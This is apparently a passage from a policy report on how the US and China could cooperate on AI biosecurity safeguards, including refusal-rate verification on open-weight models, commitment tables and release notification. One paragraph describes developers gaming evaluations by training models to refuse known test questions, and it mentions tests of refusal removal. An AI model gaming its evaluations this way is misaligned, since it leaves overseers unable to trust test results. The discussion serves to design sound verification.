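Biology has a much clearer place in Track II talks, the unofficial meetings of experts and former officials. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It calls for cooperation to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing biology, for mandatory synthesis screening, and for "technical guardrails" on AI tools used in the life sciences. It also supports work by experts from both countries on common standards for overseeing dual-use research.

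The statement shows that a Chinese arms control organisation is willing to publicly endorse AI safeguards as part of biosecurity. But it doesn't mention refusals or published weights, and "technical guardrails" could mean anything from a filter on one laboratory tool to limits on releasing a model. NTI and CACDA may have agreed on the wording partly because it doesn't specify which.

Xiao calls biological misuse and AI-enabled cyberattacks a logical starting point for the official dialogue, but nearly all of Xiao's detailed proposals are about cyber issues. They include voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities. A negative list for biology would closely resemble the common minimum of forbidden requests, so at least the format already appears in Chinese thinking.

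ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey of experts with similar results. Biosecurity controls on models were among the best topics when the results combined value with feasibility. But the specialists in US–China relations thought only two topics, neither of them biological, had a better than even chance of leading to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software. Participants in Track II talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. They know the subject and each other, but they may also overrate talks like their own.

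### Objections in Beijing and Washington

Many Chinese experts object to an American company or agency deciding what counts as safe, but they do not reject common safeguards themselves. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her comments appear in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

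Some American proposals would face that objection. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* suggests that Washington bar cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models until the models pass American safety tests. China could then adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Acting through hosts has advantages, but Beijing would see the plan as an American licence for Chinese products, particularly while American chip controls make those products harder to build.

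The chip dispute makes AI safety harder to discuss. If American officials say that Chinese models are dangerous and also that America must stay ahead of them, Chinese officials can reasonably wonder which concern comes first. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for failing to publish a clear agenda for the dialogue, which has left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

Washington has doubts too. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the *Los Angeles Times* that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warned that Washington should expect little and be guided by its own interests. Some American officials also remember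 trade and cybersecurity agreements that they came to think favoured China.

Neither country has an obvious institution to carry out an agreement. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American body is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and the process that Trump's June executive order created is voluntary and focused on cyber. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies have an interest in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. An agreement on biological tests would be of little use if no one in Beijing could require Moonshot to have its models tested, or if no one in Washington could require the same of Reflection AI.

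### What each side could check

Verification is usually one of the hardest parts of arms control, because a country has to get its inspectors into the other country or rely on spies. Loke and Casper argue that published weights avoid this problem. American testers can test the latest GLM without permission from anyone in China, and Chinese testers can do the same with Reflection AI's Beam.

The results would also be precise enough to enforce a minimum refusal rate. If a model would refuse 95 per cent of the questions in a large private collection, it would usually refuse between about 93 and 97 per cent of 400 drawn from it at random. Testers could then easily distinguish an agreed minimum of 90 per cent from GLM-5.2's refusal rate of one third.

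A developer could still cheat by training its model to refuse the questions in the test. To prevent this, each country could write its own questions from an agreed list of subjects and share only the scores. A model that did well on one country's questions and badly on the other's would arouse suspicion, although a difference in language or emphasis might also explain the gap. Tests of how easily someone can remove the refusals would need an agreed budget, so that the two countries' results were comparable.

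Closed models need repeated, unannounced tests, which testers would have to run through paid accounts that the developer doesn't recognise. Outsiders also can't observe whether a company tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, so they depend on what the company or its government chooses to disclose.

### Parallel steps and conditional promises

ChinaTalk distinguishes demonstrated cooperation, which is worthwhile whatever the other country does, from contingent cooperation, which makes sense only if the other country keeps its word. This report used that distinction earlier to favour synthesis screening over refusals, and the table uses it to compare five possible commitments on model safeguards.

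| Commitment | Worth doing alone? | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous biological abilities before release | Yes | Only through disclosure |
| Tell foreign developers about gaps in their models' refusals | Yes | Test the model again |
| Refuse a narrow set of biological requests | Mostly, because few honest customers would leave | Download open models, buy access to closed ones |
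| Filter agreed subjects out of training data | Partly, because some biologists would leave | Test the finished model and try to retrain it |
| Withhold the weights of the most dangerous models | Only if close rivals do the same | Test each model after its release |

Testing before release costs little and lets a government know what its own companies are about to publish. A narrow set of refusals also protects people in the country that adopts it, since someone in Shanghai who asks a Chinese app for help with a pathogen is most likely to threaten Shanghai. Neither step requires the two countries to trust each other. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for this kind of "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share information that makes each better at building safe models. It considers identical commitments far less important when even leading scientists don't know how to keep more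 powerful models safe.

Parallel steps are weak because each government takes only those it already wants. That was enough for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it may not be enough for biology while Chinese developers expect the danger to arrive "soon" and American officials mostly talk about hacking. Exchanging tests could do more than a promise. If Chinese scientists ran an American method on a Chinese model and found that the model gave a novice significant help, they would have a domestic reason to act, and Beijing would not have to take Washington's word for it.

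Withholding weights is contingent cooperation, and it is the most valuable commitment in the table if the next generation of models crosses a dangerous threshold. A breach would be easy to detect, because anyone could test the model on Hugging Face, but detection would come too late to prevent the harm. In most arms agreements, a country that catches a violation early can respond before the balance shifts much, but with open weights, one developer's release would undo most of the benefit of everyone else's restraint at that level of ability.

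In a more modest version, each government would tell the other, perhaps a month ahead, that one of its companies planned to publish a model above an agreed biological threshold. China's new registration system might give its officials that information, if they interpret it as covering open releases. Washington would need a similar requirement for American companies. Neither government would have to promise to stop a release. The government receiving notice could use the month to warn DNA manufacturers and health agencies, or to object before the model was published.

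ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes suggestions that a first agreement could cover model safeguards or DNA screening. For models, the two governments could start with a step short of an agreement, in which testers in each country run their own biological questions on the other's newest open models and send the developer the results privately before publishing a score. Z.ai has already warned other organisations about security flaws before a release, so it may be willing to receive a similar warning about its own model.
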